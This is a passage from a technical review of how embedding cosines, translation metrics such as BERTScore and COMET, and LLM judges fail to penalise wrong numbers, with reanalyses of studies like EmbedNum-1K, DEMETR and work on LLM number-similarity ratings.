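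The paper's examples suggest a simpler explanation. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery. The human replies included the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, and the model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The cosine was 0.9952, although no human reply gave that answer. Another model answered a question about common words at work with a bare list ("Hello, thanks, please" and so on), while the summary described the kinds of replies people gave. That pair scored 0.9795. When a separate model was used to check whether one text followed from the other, the check was positive for only 3% to 9% of the answers.

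Parupudi's average for random pairs in RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the same model, suggests that even an answer to a different question would have scored very high. Text length may add to the effect. In the toy model with a shared part, two fifty-token texts with no token in common have a cosine of $50/51$, or 0.98. On a scale like this, a score above 0.99 is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing, and changing a number would barely lower the score.

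Contrastive training usually spreads embeddings out, but not always. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six embedding models on sentence pairs with human ratings. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged a human rating of about 0.76 out of 1 in one model and 0.19 in another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while E5-base gave 82.6% of them a cosine of at least 0.8. Tacheny connects this to E5's very low training temperature of 0.01. The loss formula suggests how the temperature could have this effect. At 0.01, once the matching text's cosine is just 0.1 higher than an unrelated text's, the unrelated text contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to push it further away.

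A model can give high cosines and still rank pairs well. E5-base's ranking of the pairs agreed with the human ratings slightly better than the rankings of the other five models. Tacheny could therefore correct its scores with a curve that converts each cosine into the corresponding human rating. But such a curve always rises, so it can't change the order of two pairs. If a copy with the wrong number scores above a correct paraphrase, it will still score higher after the correction.

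Removing the shared part from the embeddings has a similar limit. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, the median cosine between two arbitrary papers was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the average embedding, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each dimension, which made the scores much easier to interpret. In the toy model, however, removing the shared part only lowers the cosine of the value-changed pair from 0.991 back to 0.9, still above the correct paraphrase's 0.7.

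Some models have a more serious form of crowding, in which a few directions account for much of the variation between texts. In GPT-2, a single coordinate accounts for 41% of this variation. Parupudi found that removing the ten strongest directions from the nine most affected models raised the average correlation between their cosine similarities and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Doing the same in the other ten models made the results slightly worse.

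### Whether the number is in the vector at all

A value-changed pair can have a high cosine either because the embedding has lost the number or because it contains the number in a form that has little effect on the cosine. Researchers can tell these apart with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the number from the embedding. If the probe succeeds, the embedding contains the number.

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, embedded numbers without a sentence around them, using models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, and fitted a linear model to recover the values. For decimals between 0 and 1, the linear model explained at least 95% of the variation in the numbers (an R-squared of at least 0.95) for all three providers. R-squared was lower for some other kinds of number, such as sets of positive and negative whole numbers,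 where it was as low as 0.48 for Google's model.

Even with an R-squared of 0.95, the typical error is about 0.065 if the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is accurate enough to tell 0.15 from 0.5, but not from 0.16.

Davies and colleagues also looked at the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The inputs differed only in their value, so if the embeddings moved along a straight line as the number grew, this component would explain all of the variation. It explained less than 40% according to the abstract, although the detailed results include one figure of 44%, so most of the movement was in other directions. Davies and colleagues call this noise, but some of it may be useful information that doesn't fit on a straight line, such as the individual digits. Either way, the cosine combines the movement in all directions, so it doesn't reliably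 grow or shrink with the difference between two numbers.

Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, has a short proof that an embedding can hold a detail perfectly while the cosine favours the wrong text. Lin's subject is descriptions of visual experiences, but the argument carries over to grading. Let $u$ be a unit vector for the wording of the reference answer and $u'$ one for the wording of a correct paraphrase, with a cosine of $\rho$ between them. Add one more coordinate for the value, equal to $\epsilon$ if the value is right and $-\epsilon$ if it is wrong. The reference answer is then $(u,\epsilon)$, the correct paraphrase is $(u',\epsilon)$, and a copy of the reference with the wrong value is $(u,-\epsilon)$. The copy gets the higher cosine whenever

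$$2\epsilon^2<1-\rho$$

For example, with $\rho=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the paraphrase scores 0.904 and the wrong copy scores 0.923. A probe that used only the last coordinate would detect the wrong value every time.

Lin's experiments show the same pattern with real embeddings, though not with numbers. In one test, a small MiniLM model had to score a faithful paraphrase above a nearly identical sentence with the opposite meaning. It failed every time when the sentences differed in duration, motion, location or control over what the person saw. Yet linear probes on MiniLM embeddings could tell the opposite meanings apart with an average accuracy of 83.9% across seven kinds of difference (chance is 50%). The probes were trained on examples of each difference, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) similarly finds that a linear probe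 can read positive and negative sentiment from embeddings, although sentiment has little influence on their cosine.

For numbers with units, the evidence is more mixed. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared cosine similarity with a linear model that could weight each dimension of the embedding separately. For one E5 model, agreement with the correct ranking of measurement pairs rose from 44.7 to 51.4 out of a perfect 100. The largest gain for any model was about 12 points, and that model still reached only about 48. Cosine similarity was leaving some of the information unused, but reweighting the dimensions left most of the problem unsolved. The rest of the information may be missing from these embeddings or present in a form that a linear model can't use.

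### The cost of giving details more weight

If training examples rarely require a model to separate two values, one could add examples that do. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tried this with other small edits. They trained four embedding models to separate sentences from copies with a negation, swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") or a changed spatial relation. The models became better at recognising negations and spatial changes, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear. Performance on ordinary search tasks fell by 8% to 9% for three models and by 40% for the fourth. Ralev and colleagues attribute the loss to the single cosine, which has to reflect both the topic and the details. Part of the loss may have occurred because each model trained for the same length of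 time with and without the edited sentences, so adding them left less time for ordinary examples.

In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict, which they called the granularity dilemma. They built a test in which a model has to find Chinese image captions that match a short phrase, such as "purple flower". They then trained a small BGE model in two ways: on summaries and long questions, which capture a text's overall meaning, and on keywords, which capture its details. The table gives the scores on this test and on two existing tests with product and video titles. The scores measure the quality of the top ten search results, out of 100.

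| Training | Captions | Product titles | Video titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.86 | 64.55 | 69.91 |
| Summaries | 84.61 | 62.45 | 67.47 |
| Keywords | 88.57 | 58.26 | 61.58 |
| Both | 91.83 | 60.24 | 65.16 |

Training on keywords improved the detailed matching by almost ten points but lowered scores by more than six points on product titles and eight on video titles. One failure involved a query about the Chinese edition of season 2 of the television series *Alone*. The model trained on keywords could put too much weight on "Season 2" or "Chinese" and too little on the name of the show.

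Xu and colleagues suspect that training on the keywords made the model sensitive to every detail but didn't teach it which ones matter most. Real search queries provide some of that information, because people's clicks show what they were looking for. If they are right, better training data might reduce the conflict. How much a number matters also depends on the task. Someone searching for *Alone* would probably rather see the wrong season than a different show, while a teacher checking an explanation of `int num = 15;` needs the value to be right.

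## Controlled tests of embeddings and learned metrics

The simplest way to find out how much a number affects a similarity score is to change only the number and recompute the score. Deng and colleagues built such a test for embeddings. Machine translation researchers have built several for learned metrics, which are neural models that score a text against a reference text.

### Threshold questions in EmbedNum-1K

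Deng and colleagues built their test set, EmbedNum-1K, from 4,966 questions about financial data, each with a matching database query. They kept the 545 questions whose query contained a "greater than" or "less than" sign, exactly one number and no dates. DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, then wrote the opposite of each question. For example, it paired "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" with a question about ratios below 200. (The P/E ratio is a share's price divided by the company's earnings per share.) The final set has 1,000 questions, half of each kind.

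DeepSeek also wrote a right and a wrong answer to each question, identical except for the number. For the question about ratios above 200, they could be "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180". An embedding model gets a question right if the question's embedding has a higher cosine similarity to the right answer's embedding than to the wrong one's. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

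The original set uses whole numbers from 1 to 999, and 17 variants present the numbers in other formats. Deng and colleagues tested 13 models on all 18 sets. Five were small encoders such as RoBERTa and MiniLM, with at most 125 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). Six were built from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two were commercial.

Average accuracy over all models and formats was 54%. The models built from language models averaged 56% and the small encoders 51%. The format of the number made a large difference:

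| Example of the format | Average accuracy of the 13 models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| 8 percentage | 60.6% | 71.0% |
| 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| 0.08 | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| 80 | 54.9% | 61.9% |
| 77 | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| 235 (the original set, 1 to 999) | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| 8000 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

NV-Embed-v2's 74.2% is the highest figure for any model and format. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases, so many of the lower figures are indistinguishable from guessing. On the original set, Deng and colleagues found only two models clearly above chance in their significance tests, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on the borderline.

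Deng and colleagues suggest that accuracy differs between formats because it falls as the number of significant figures rises, and because models are more likely to split long numbers into several tokens. Neither explanation fits all the results. The number 8000 has one significant figure, like 0.8, but accuracy on it was close to chance. Most models split 0.8 into several tokens, yet it was the easiest format. Writing whole numbers as words raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, and text-embedding-3-small did slightly worse with words.

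Fin-E5, a version of E5-Mistral with extra training on financial texts, did no better overall than the original. Having models rank 10 or 100 candidate answers instead of two also made little difference, and the best result was still about 53%. Converting the amounts of money into different currencies affected some models. Linq-Embed-Mistral's accuracy was 56.2% in dollars and 51.1% in yen, perhaps because the same sum is a much larger number in yen.

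Deng and colleagues also tested whether models handle common numbers better than rare ones, and found no consistent advantage. They estimated how common a number was from the length of its token's vector. This result is hard to interpret because they treated short vectors as a sign of frequent tokens in the September 2025 version of the paper, but long vectors in the 2026 conference version.

### Accuracy near chance and sensitivity to numbers

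The threshold questions in EmbedNum-1K are harder than value-changed pairs. To grade an explanation of `int num = 15;`, a model only has to distinguish 5 from 15. For a threshold question, it has to determine whether a value satisfies a condition, even though it embeds the question and the answers separately and the cosine measures only how close the embeddings are.

Even an embedding that represented quantity perfectly could fail this test. Suppose the cosine between two texts fell steadily as the difference between their numbers grew. For the question about ratios above 200, the answers 220 and 180 would tie, because both are 20 away from 200. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, the model would correctly score an answer of 20% above one of 5%, because 20 is nearer to 15. For a question about who owns under 15%, it would wrongly score them in the same order. Its accuracy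 could therefore be near 50% even though its scores responded to every change in value.

The separate results for the two kinds of question suggest that real models do respond to the numbers. Accuracy on the original set averaged about 59% for "above" questions and 44% for "below" questions. Deng and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in reliability and advise caution in medicine and finance. A simpler reading is that the models tended to choose the larger number, and that the question's direction had almost no effect on the choice. The larger number is always the right answer to an "above" question and the wrong answer to a "below" question, so the models chose it about 59% of the time for "above" questions and 56% of the time for "below" questions. For RoBERTa, both figures were 60%.

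Eleven of the 13 models preferred the larger number, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct chose it about two-thirds of the time for both "above" and "below" questions. A model that had lost the number entirely would have no reason to prefer the larger one. The preference possibly arises because thresholds tend to be round numbers. A value a little above 200 usually starts with the same digit as 200, while a value a little below it starts with a 1, so the larger answer looks more like the question. Nobody has tested this explanation. The low accuracy mostly shows that the models can't apply "above" and "below" to the numbers, which is a different failure from giving 15 and 5 the same embedding.

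### Sentences with adjacent numbers

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the grading problem. Deng and colleagues wrote a sentence about a shareholder called John Smith who "holds a {X} shareholding" and filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000. They embedded the sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and computed the cosine similarity between each sentence and the next, such as those with 15 and 16. These are value-changed pairs in the strictest sense, because only the number differs.

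The cosines clustered near 1. When Deng and colleagues embedded the numbers without the sentence, the cosines between neighbours varied more and reached lower values. They conclude that the context takes up most of the embedding's capacity and weakens the numerical detail. However, the result could also occur without a shortage of capacity, because an embedding can hold a detail that barely affects the cosine, as in Lin's proof.

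The experiment confirms that two texts with different numbers can get a very high cosine, but it covers one model and one sentence. It also compares 15 only with 16, not with a more distant number such as 5. Most importantly, it includes no correct paraphrase for comparison. A cosine of 0.99 for the wrong number would do little harm if correct rewordings scored 0.995, but a lot if they scored 0.9.

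In a related test, Deng and colleagues removed the financial context from the threshold questions, so that the model had to match "Which number is above 200?" with "220" or "180". They report that models generally did better. All six models built from language models improved, and the best reached 57%. But four of the five small encoders did slightly worse, as did text-embedding-3-small. If models failed because the surrounding words obscured the number, removing those words should have helped these models too.

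### An adjusted R-squared above 1

Deng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recover the number from the embedding. They concluded that numbers are easier to recover from the small encoders than from the models built from language models, the reverse of the threshold results. This made them doubt that probes are very informative about practical performance.

The figures behind this conclusion are odd. They are values of adjusted R-squared, and all of them are greater than 1, from 1.01 to 4.98. Ordinary R-squared is never greater than 1. The adjusted version corrects it for the number of inputs that the model had to work with:

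$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $p$ is the number of inputs, which are the dimensions of the embedding. The correction makes sense when there are many more texts than dimensions. If there are more dimensions than texts, $n-p-1$ is negative, so the formula adds to 1 instead of subtracting from it, and a worse fit gives a larger value. Adjusted R-squared can exceed 1 only when $n-p-1$ is negative.

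It is possible to work backwards to the ordinary R-squared. The 2025 version states that the probe learned from 70% of the answer embeddings and that the test used the other 30%. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions, so its value of 4.98 requires fewer than 385 texts. Thirty per cent of 1,000 is 300, which fits. On that assumption, the formula gives:

| Model | Dimensions | Published adjusted value | Implied R-squared |
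|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 4.98 | −0.13 |
| finance-embeddings | 768 | 1.99 | −0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 768 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| MPNet | 768 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 3,584 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Five other models | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 1.03 | 0.88 |

A negative R-squared on new texts means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The probe therefore failed for MiniLM and finance-embeddings, the two models with the highest published values. The implied values for the largest models could be off by about 0.06 because the published values are rounded, so the order within the lower half of the table is uncertain. Even so, the implied values don't support the claim that encoders are easier to probe, and they don't conflict with the threshold results.

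The higher R-squared values suggest that many embeddings contain the number even when it hardly affects the cosine. They don't show that the embeddings contain it precisely, because if the numbers were spread evenly between 1 and 999, an R-squared of 0.87 would leave a typical error of about 100. The probe may also have relied partly on the wording, since a sentence about P/E ratios and one about percentage holdings tend to contain numbers of different sizes.

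### How BERTScore matches a wrong number

A learned metric doesn't have to reduce each text to a single vector. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed for judging translations and image captions, keeps a vector for every token. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Let $x_i$ be the token vectors of the reference text and $\hat x_j$ those of the text to be scored, all of length 1, so that a dot product is a cosine. The score combines two averages:

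$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,x_i\cdot\hat x_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,x_i\cdot\hat x_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall ($R$) measures how well the scored text covers the reference. Precision ($P$) measures how much of the scored text has a counterpart in the reference. $F$ is the usual final score.

Suppose that both texts have ten tokens and differ only in the number. Nine tokens match perfectly, and the wrong number's best match is the right number, with a cosine of, say, 0.9. Recall is then

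$$R=\frac{9\times 1+0.9}{10}=0.99$$

and precision and $F$ are also 0.99. A correct paraphrase that replaces three words with synonyms, each matching at 0.85, scores only 0.955. In a forty-token explanation, the wrong number would cost a quarter of a percentage point.

The real drop is somewhat larger, because each token's vector depends on the rest of the sentence. If changing the number lowered the other nine matches to 0.98, the score would be 0.972. BERTScore can detect swapped numbers only because of this dependence on context. "Change num from 5 to 15" and "change num from 15 to 5" contain the same tokens, so each token has an identical counterpart in the other text.

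Zhang and colleagues offer an option that gives rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. A number that appears in 1% of the texts gets a weight of 4.6. If the other nine tokens have an average weight of 2, recall falls to about 0.98 instead of 0.99. That doubles the penalty, but it is still small. A common value such as 0 or 1 would get less weight than a rare one, although it can matter just as much in a program.

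They also found that scores fall in a narrow range, and they suggest widening it by subtracting $b$, the average score of random pairs, and dividing by $1-b$. If $b$ were 0.85, the score of 0.99 would become 0.93. Like Tacheny's correction for cosines, this rescaling makes the scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged.

### COMET and mistranslated numbers

Unlike BERTScore, the translation metric COMET is trained to account for how serious an error is. It takes the original sentence, the translation and a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. If raters give lower ratings for wrong numbers, COMET could learn to do the same.

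Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that the versions of COMET available at the time had not learned to detect differences in numbers well. They had a model produce 100 translations of each sentence, between English and German, and used a metric to choose the translation most similar to all the others. Choosing among so many candidates exposes errors that the metric tolerates. In one case, the German original and the reference translation gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the translation COMET favoured gave 1980.

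Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers in the chosen translations by hand. In translations chosen using BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. The error rate was 4.6% with chrF++, which mainly counts shared sequences of characters, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

They then measured the penalties directly. They took a correct human translation, changed one number, name or ordinary noun, and recorded how far the average score against the 100 samples fell. Some changes added, removed or replaced one character, and others replaced the whole word or number. The metrics use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column:

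| What changed | COMET (2020) | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.037 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| A name | 0.068 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| An ordinary noun | 0.232 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

COMET penalised a changed noun about six times as much as a changed number, whereas BLEU penalised changed numbers more. Amrhein and Sennrich write that chrF++ also penalised changed names and numbers more than changed nouns, but their detailed results show this only for names. chrF++ penalised changed numbers slightly less than changed nouns, possibly because numbers are short and contain few characters to mismatch. For BLEU, the samples often used a different noun from the human translation, and changing a word that already fails to match does not lower the BLEU score. The samples presumably matched the human translation's numbers more often, so BLEU's result is not evidence that it treats numbers as more important.

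The comparison with nouns also makes COMET look a little worse than it is. Changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, and a random replacement noun can turn the sentence into nonsense, whereas a sentence with a random number normally still reads well. Part of the gap may therefore come from COMET giving lower scores to odd sentences.

In the same experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the human translation with a second correct one, and COMET's score moved by 0.111 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. Changing one digit lowered the score by only 0.024 for translations into English and 0.011 for translations into German. The choice between two correct wordings affected the score about five to ten times as much as a wrong digit, so a low score could easily mean that the translator had chosen different words.

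Low-quality samples were not the main cause of the gap between the number and noun penalties. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the 100 samples with two human reference translations, the penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns, so the noun penalty was still more than five times as large.

They also tried to correct the weakness through training. They added about 61,000 translations with wrong numbers or names to roughly 640,000 ordinary training examples, and lowered the human ratings of the altered ones by a fixed amount. The largest reduction raised the average penalty for a changed number from 0.037 to 0.393, which was more than the new penalty for a changed noun. The metric's agreement with human rankings of translation systems hardly changed. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun, and adding more altered examples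 didn't help further.

Amrhein and Sennrich stress that the blind spot was hard to remove completely. When the retrained COMET chose among the 100 samples, the English to German translations it picked still had less accurate numbers than those picked by BLEU and chrF++. For German to English, it did better than chrF++ but not BLEU. Still, a tenfold rise in the penalty shows that the insensitivity came largely from the training data, which probably had too few real examples of wrong numbers with low ratings for COMET to learn from.

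### DEMETR: ranking an error and penalising it

Later the same year, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, tested 14 metrics on English translations from ten languages. They altered the translations with 35 kinds of change, most of them errors, and had about 1,000 examples of each kind. To create number errors, they replaced correct numbers with plausible wrong ones. In one translation, they changed the year China opened its consulate in Houston from 1979 to 1997.

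Karpinska and colleagues first counted how often each metric scored the original translation above the altered copy. Most of the learned metrics did very well. On the errors they class as critical, which include wrong numbers, negations and names, BERTScore ranked the original higher 98% of the time and COMET 96%, compared with 80% for BLEU. The main exception among the learned metrics was COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference translation. It ranked the original higher for 84% of critical errors, and numbers were among its weak points.

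A correct ranking can hide a very small difference, so they also measured how far the score fell, as a share of the fall caused by deleting the whole translation:

$$z=\frac{\text{score of original}-\text{score of altered copy}}{\text{score of original}-\text{score of empty text}}$$

For BERTScore, $z$ was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, so removing the capitals lowered the score more than seven times as much. Across the learned metrics, $z$ ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for a wrong number. It ranged from 0.086 to 0.72 for repeating the last word until it appeared four times, a minor error that leaves the meaning clear. Human evaluators, by contrast, tend to treat errors of accuracy as more serious than errors of fluency. *ACES* (2022), another collection of tests for translation metrics, concentrates on accuracy partly for this reason.

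The two measurements matter for different uses. If a program has to choose between two versions of the same explanation, one with the right value and the other with the wrong one, BERTScore will usually score the correct version higher. A grader rarely has both versions. It compares the score of one student's answer with a pass mark, so the size of the penalty matters. An answer that loses 4% of the available range for a wrong number will normally pass if other students' answers lose more for different wording.

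### Newer translation metrics

Successors to the metrics in these two studies include xCOMET and MetricX. *AskQE* (2025) tested versions of both that don't need a reference translation. They did better in one respect, penalizing changes in meaning more than spelling errors. For translations from English into Spanish, xCOMET's average score was 0.926 after a spelling error and 0.712 after a change that altered the meaning. The corresponding MetricX scores, where higher means a worse translation, were 1.8 and 6.5. The results for French were similar.

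MetricX also penalized harmless rewording. Replacing a word with a synonym gave an average error score of 3.3 in Spanish, almost the same as the 3.5 for leaving out important content. The test has no separate category for numbers, so the high error scores for altered meanings may not extend to a change from 15 to 5.

The most recent test, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), compared COMET, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to judge the translation. All four had blind spots, and MetricX-24 did best overall. To find out which errors matter to scholars, experts reviewed 150 passages that they had picked for their difficulty, including some with numbers. But wrong numbers are again missing from the eight kinds of error in the final test. The closest kind is a wrong title, such as "king"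 for "duke".

The design of this test would work well for pairs in which a value has been changed. Quinjica and colleagues included 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with an acceptable variation, such as a name spelled without a space or a sentence divided differently. A metric should lower its score for the first group and leave it nearly unchanged for the second. Deng and colleagues' shareholder sentences had no such control, so they can't show whether a wrong number lowers the score more than a harmless change of wording does.

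Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, argue that BLEU and COMET may give a wrong number only a nominal penalty, because the error is often a single token. They didn't measure the penalty. Rather than rely on these metrics, they listed every acceptable way of writing each number and checked whether the translation contained one of them. For example, the Chinese for 143 million could appear in English as "143 million", "0.143 billion" or the full string of digits.

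By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, mistranslated about 26% of large units such as "billion" from English into Chinese and 13% from Chinese into English. In one sentence about a company's finances, it turned assets of 350 billion dollars into 35 billion.

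## Experiments on how language models rate the similarity of two numbers

An LLM judge can compare 15 with 5 directly, but its score for two sentences also depends on the rest of the wording, so the score doesn't show how similar it would rate the numbers alone. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers without any surrounding sentences.

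The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt asked for only a similarity rating from 0 to 1. Each model rated every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, which made a million ratings per model, and the researchers averaged the two ratings for each pair.

The researchers used numbers only up to 999 so that each would be a single token, although Mixtral may split numbers into digits, as the related model Mistral does.

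### Edit distance and log-linear distance

Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Levenshtein edit distance treats each number as a string of characters. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turn one string into the other. If $a'$ and $b'$ are the strings $a$ and $b$ without their first characters, then

$$d_{\text{Lev}}(a,b)=\begin{cases}\text{length of } a & \text{if } b \text{ is empty}\\ \text{length of } b & \text{if } a \text{ is empty}\\ d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b') & \text{if the first characters match}\\ 1+\min\{d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b),\ d_{\text{Lev}}(a,b'),\ d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b')\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

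The number 15 is one edit away from both 5 and 16, because deleting the 1 gives 5 and replacing the 5 with a 6 gives 16.

Log-linear distance depends on the values instead:

$$d_{\text{Log}}(x,y)=1-e^{-|\log x-\log y|}$$

The exponential equals the smaller number divided by the larger, so the distance is the difference between the numbers as a share of the larger one. For 15 and 5 it is $10/15$, or 0.667, and for 15 and 16 it is $1/16$, or 0.0625. The measure reflects a finding from psychology that people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. For example, 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, while 500 and 510, which also differ by 10, are about 0.02 apart.

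| Value in the code | Value in the answer | Edit distance | Log-linear distance | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 15 | fifteen | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| 15 | 16 | 1 | 0.0625 | No |
| 15 | 20 | 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.667 | No |
| 15 | 150 | 1 | 0.9 | No |

Neither measure is suitable for checking an explanation of `int num = 15;`, where any value other than 15 is wrong. Edit distance puts the correct "fifteen" further from 15 than any of the wrong answers. Log-linear distance handles "fifteen" correctly, but it rates 16 as almost right. It also gives very small distances for off-by-one errors in large numbers. If a student says that a loop runs 99 times when it runs 100, the distance is only 0.01.

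The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Marjieh and colleagues add 0.0001 to every number before they apply the formula. The formula then puts 0 almost as far from 1 as from 999.

### What the ratings follow

Marjieh and colleagues converted log-linear distance and edit distance into similarities and fitted a linear regression to see how well they predict the ratings. Together, the two measures explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings (an R-squared of 0.726), averaged over the six models. Log-linear distance alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. These add up to more than 73% because numbers that are close in value often share digits. Replacing log-linear distance with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the combined figure to 57%.

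The researchers then repeated the experiment with each number written inside `int()` or `str()`, the Python functions that convert a value to a whole number or to text. The last column below is the combined figure minus the figure for log-linear distance alone, which is the part of the variation that only edit distance explains.

| How the prompt writes the numbers | Both distances | Log-linear alone | Edit alone | Added by edit distance |
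|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| `int(15)` | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| `str(15)` | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Writing `int()` reduced the influence of the digits by about a third. With `str()`, the ratings still followed the values more closely than the digits, possibly because the prompt referred to the two items as "numbers".

Individual models differed widely from these averages. For Llama 3.1 70B, log-linear distance alone explained 78% of the variation and edit distance alone 11%. For GPT-4o the figures were 43% and 36%, so its ratings depended on shared digits almost as much as on closeness in value. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o how "close" the numbers were, instead of how "similar", its ratings moved towards the `int()` pattern, but shared digits still had some effect.

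Writing the numbers in base 4 strengthened the effect of the digits. In base 4, 15 is 33 and 16 is 100, so two neighbouring values can have no digits in common. The share that edit distance alone explained rose to 37% for Llama 3.1 70B and 43% for GPT-4o, in both cases more than the share that log-linear distance explained. The models' training data presumably contains far fewer numbers in base 4 than in base 10, which would make the values harder to infer and the models more reliant on the digits.

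R-squared, like a correlation, doesn't depend on how high the ratings are, so these figures don't show what rating any model gave to 15 and 5. When Marjieh and colleagues allowed some randomness in the replies, the average rating also moved by 0.04 to 0.10 from run to run, depending on the model.

Still, partial credit for a wrong number could raise the score of a whole sentence. In the formula from *C-STS*, the overall rating is a weighted average over separate aspects. If a judge gives the value of num half the weight and finds everything else identical, the sentences' score depends on how it compares 15 and 5. The sentences score 0.5 if the judge counts the numbers as completely different, 0.67 if it rates them by log-linear distance (a similarity of one third), and 0.83 if it rates them by edit distance on the scale that Marjieh and colleagues used (a similarity of two thirds). The last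 score is close to GPT-4's 0.8 for the explanation with the wrong value, although nothing in GPT-4's reply indicates that it reached its score this way.

### Both distances inside the model

Marjieh and colleagues also looked for the two distances in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, and trained one linear probe to predict log-linear distance from it and another to predict edit distance. They trained the probes on 9,500 pairs and tested them on 250,000.

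The first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with log-linear distance, and the second probe's correlated at 0.65 with edit distance. The vector therefore contained information about both distances, but the probes did not separate them cleanly. The second probe's predictions also correlated at 0.53 with log-linear distance, about twice the correlation of 0.27 between the two distances.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how language models, including BERT and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, represent the numbers from 1 to 9. The cosine between the vectors of two numbers fell steadily as the difference between the numbers grew. Edit distance can't explain this pattern, because any two different single digits are one edit apart.

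In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied larger numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and found that differences in log value explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between vectors, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. But a model can have this structure without using it. In the early layers, altering the vectors along the direction that represents size changed comparisons about four times as much as a random alteration did. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. Marjieh and colleagues took their vectors from layer 25 of 32 in a closely related model, so the success of their probes doesn't show that the rating depended on the information they detected.

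### Choosing a test tube

The question of how similar two bare numbers are has no correct answer, and a person might also find 101 and 111 alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task that has one. The target is a compound at a certain concentration, such as 785 parts per million, and the model has to choose the more similar of two test tubes. One contains 685 parts per million, which differs from 785 in one digit but by 100 in value. The other contains 791 parts per million, which differs in two digits but by only 6 in value.

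They created 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers, and presented the tubes in both orders. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices for the best model and the two worst:

| Model | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

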